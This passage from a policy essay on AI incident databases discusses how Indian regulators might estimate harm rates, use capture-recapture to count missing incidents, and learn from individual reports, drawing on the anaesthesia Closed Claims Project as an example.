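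These estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's own figures, which the researchers applied to all chatbots. OpenAI had measured its models' responses in "challenging" conversations, so the true share of bad responses was probably lower. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated only a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use fell. The incident databases contributed only a few individual cases. For a question like this, an Indian regulator would learn more by requiring chatbot companies to disclose usage and test results than by waiting for incident reports.

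Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) give the broadest estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance. They combined public incidents, lawsuits, and companies' figures on harmful content and banned accounts into one index, and measures of AI use into another. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index roughly doubled each year, while the use index grew by about 350% a year. The ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80% over the period, which they take as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable.

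Under the reporting equation, the ratio could also have fallen because AI failures became too ordinary to make the news, even if the systems had not improved. Trout and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suspect that under-reporting is growing. They also had only three years of data, and their index mixes actual harms with harms that companies prevented. The ratio still fell whichever single data source they removed, so the fall is probably not a quirk of one source. But the lead author works for an AI insurance company, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI is insurable.

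Sood's office also wants the database to guide regulation, which would eventually mean checking whether a rule had worked. Abraham and colleagues tried this with 296 deepfake incidents. They found that their measure of risk fell after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, but not after later measures such as the EU's AI Act. But there were very few incidents in 2020, and they estimated exposure from the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. I wouldn't base a policy on this result. A good rule could even increase the number of reports by encouraging victims to come forward.

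### Using overlap to estimate what is missing

Two incomplete lists can sometimes reveal how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one source lists 60 incidents, another lists 40, and 12 are on both. The second source found 12 of the first source's 60, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all incidents, its 40 must be a fifth of the total:

estimated total = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 different incidents between them, so about 112 would be missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations.

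The method assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the second. This assumption fails when both lists draw on the same news stories. If that raised the overlap from 12 to 30, the estimated total would fall to 80, and few incidents would seem to be missing. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend heavily on news, so an estimate based on their overlap would probably be much too low.

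The estimate can also be too high. If one list came from hospital staff and the other from journalists, they might cover such different cases that few appeared on both. Failed matches also raise the estimate. If anonymisation prevented analysts from recognising four of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300.

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records, shows how importing other lists can prevent a database from using them to check for missing cases. The project abandoned a plan to estimate missing accidents by comparing the collection with two global lists because it had already imported both, and would have been comparing the collection with part of itself.

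India could easily repeat this mistake if it imported records as the CeRAI paper proposes, so the operator should exclude the imported records from any overlap estimate. It would be better to compare banks' confidential reports with borrowers' complaints, though these wouldn't be fully independent either, because a persistent borrower might prompt the bank to file a report.

Some harms are too private or widespread for incident reporting. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from providers for these. For wrongful welfare decisions, officials could check a random sample of rejected applications. If 50 of 1,000 rejections were wrong, they could estimate an error rate of about 5% among all rejections, even if no one had filed a report.

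### What reports do well without statistics

A single report can reveal a failure that nobody had thought to test for. The AI Incident Database gives the example of a system that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate. An engineer can learn from this without knowing how often it happens.

A few reports can also reveal a repeated cause or a shared vendor. Two reports about the same supplier's model are reason enough to call the supplier and warn its other customers. McGregor points out that governments have their own interest in collecting reports of such failures because they use so much AI.

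Incident reports can also improve safety tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sorts incidents involving AI agents into twelve kinds of setting. It found that the 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a security test for agents, covered only three of them. The paper warns that the registry's counts mostly reflect who publishes incidents, but this matters little for finding gaps in a test. The IndiaAI Safety Institute could use Indian reports in the same way.

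Finding the cause of a failure takes more detail than public databases provide. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they lack activity logs and information about the system and its tools. One entry attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", but a developer couldn't tell from that label what to change.

In medicine, detailed records of injuries have led to changes in safety standards. In the 1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting closed malpractice claims from insurers for what became the Closed Claims Project. Reviewers found that many of the worst injuries occurred because patients weren't getting enough oxygen, sometimes after a doctor had put the breathing tube into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe. They judged that monitors for blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide could have prevented many of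 these injuries, and the society added both to its standards.

Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to sharply reduce deaths. Other improvements in anaesthesia also contributed. The claims couldn't show how often anaesthesia went wrong, because insurers didn't know how many patients had received it. But reviewers could use the medical records in the files to work out what had happened to each patient. Indian analysts would need the system's logs to do the same for a faulty lending model or diagnostic tool.
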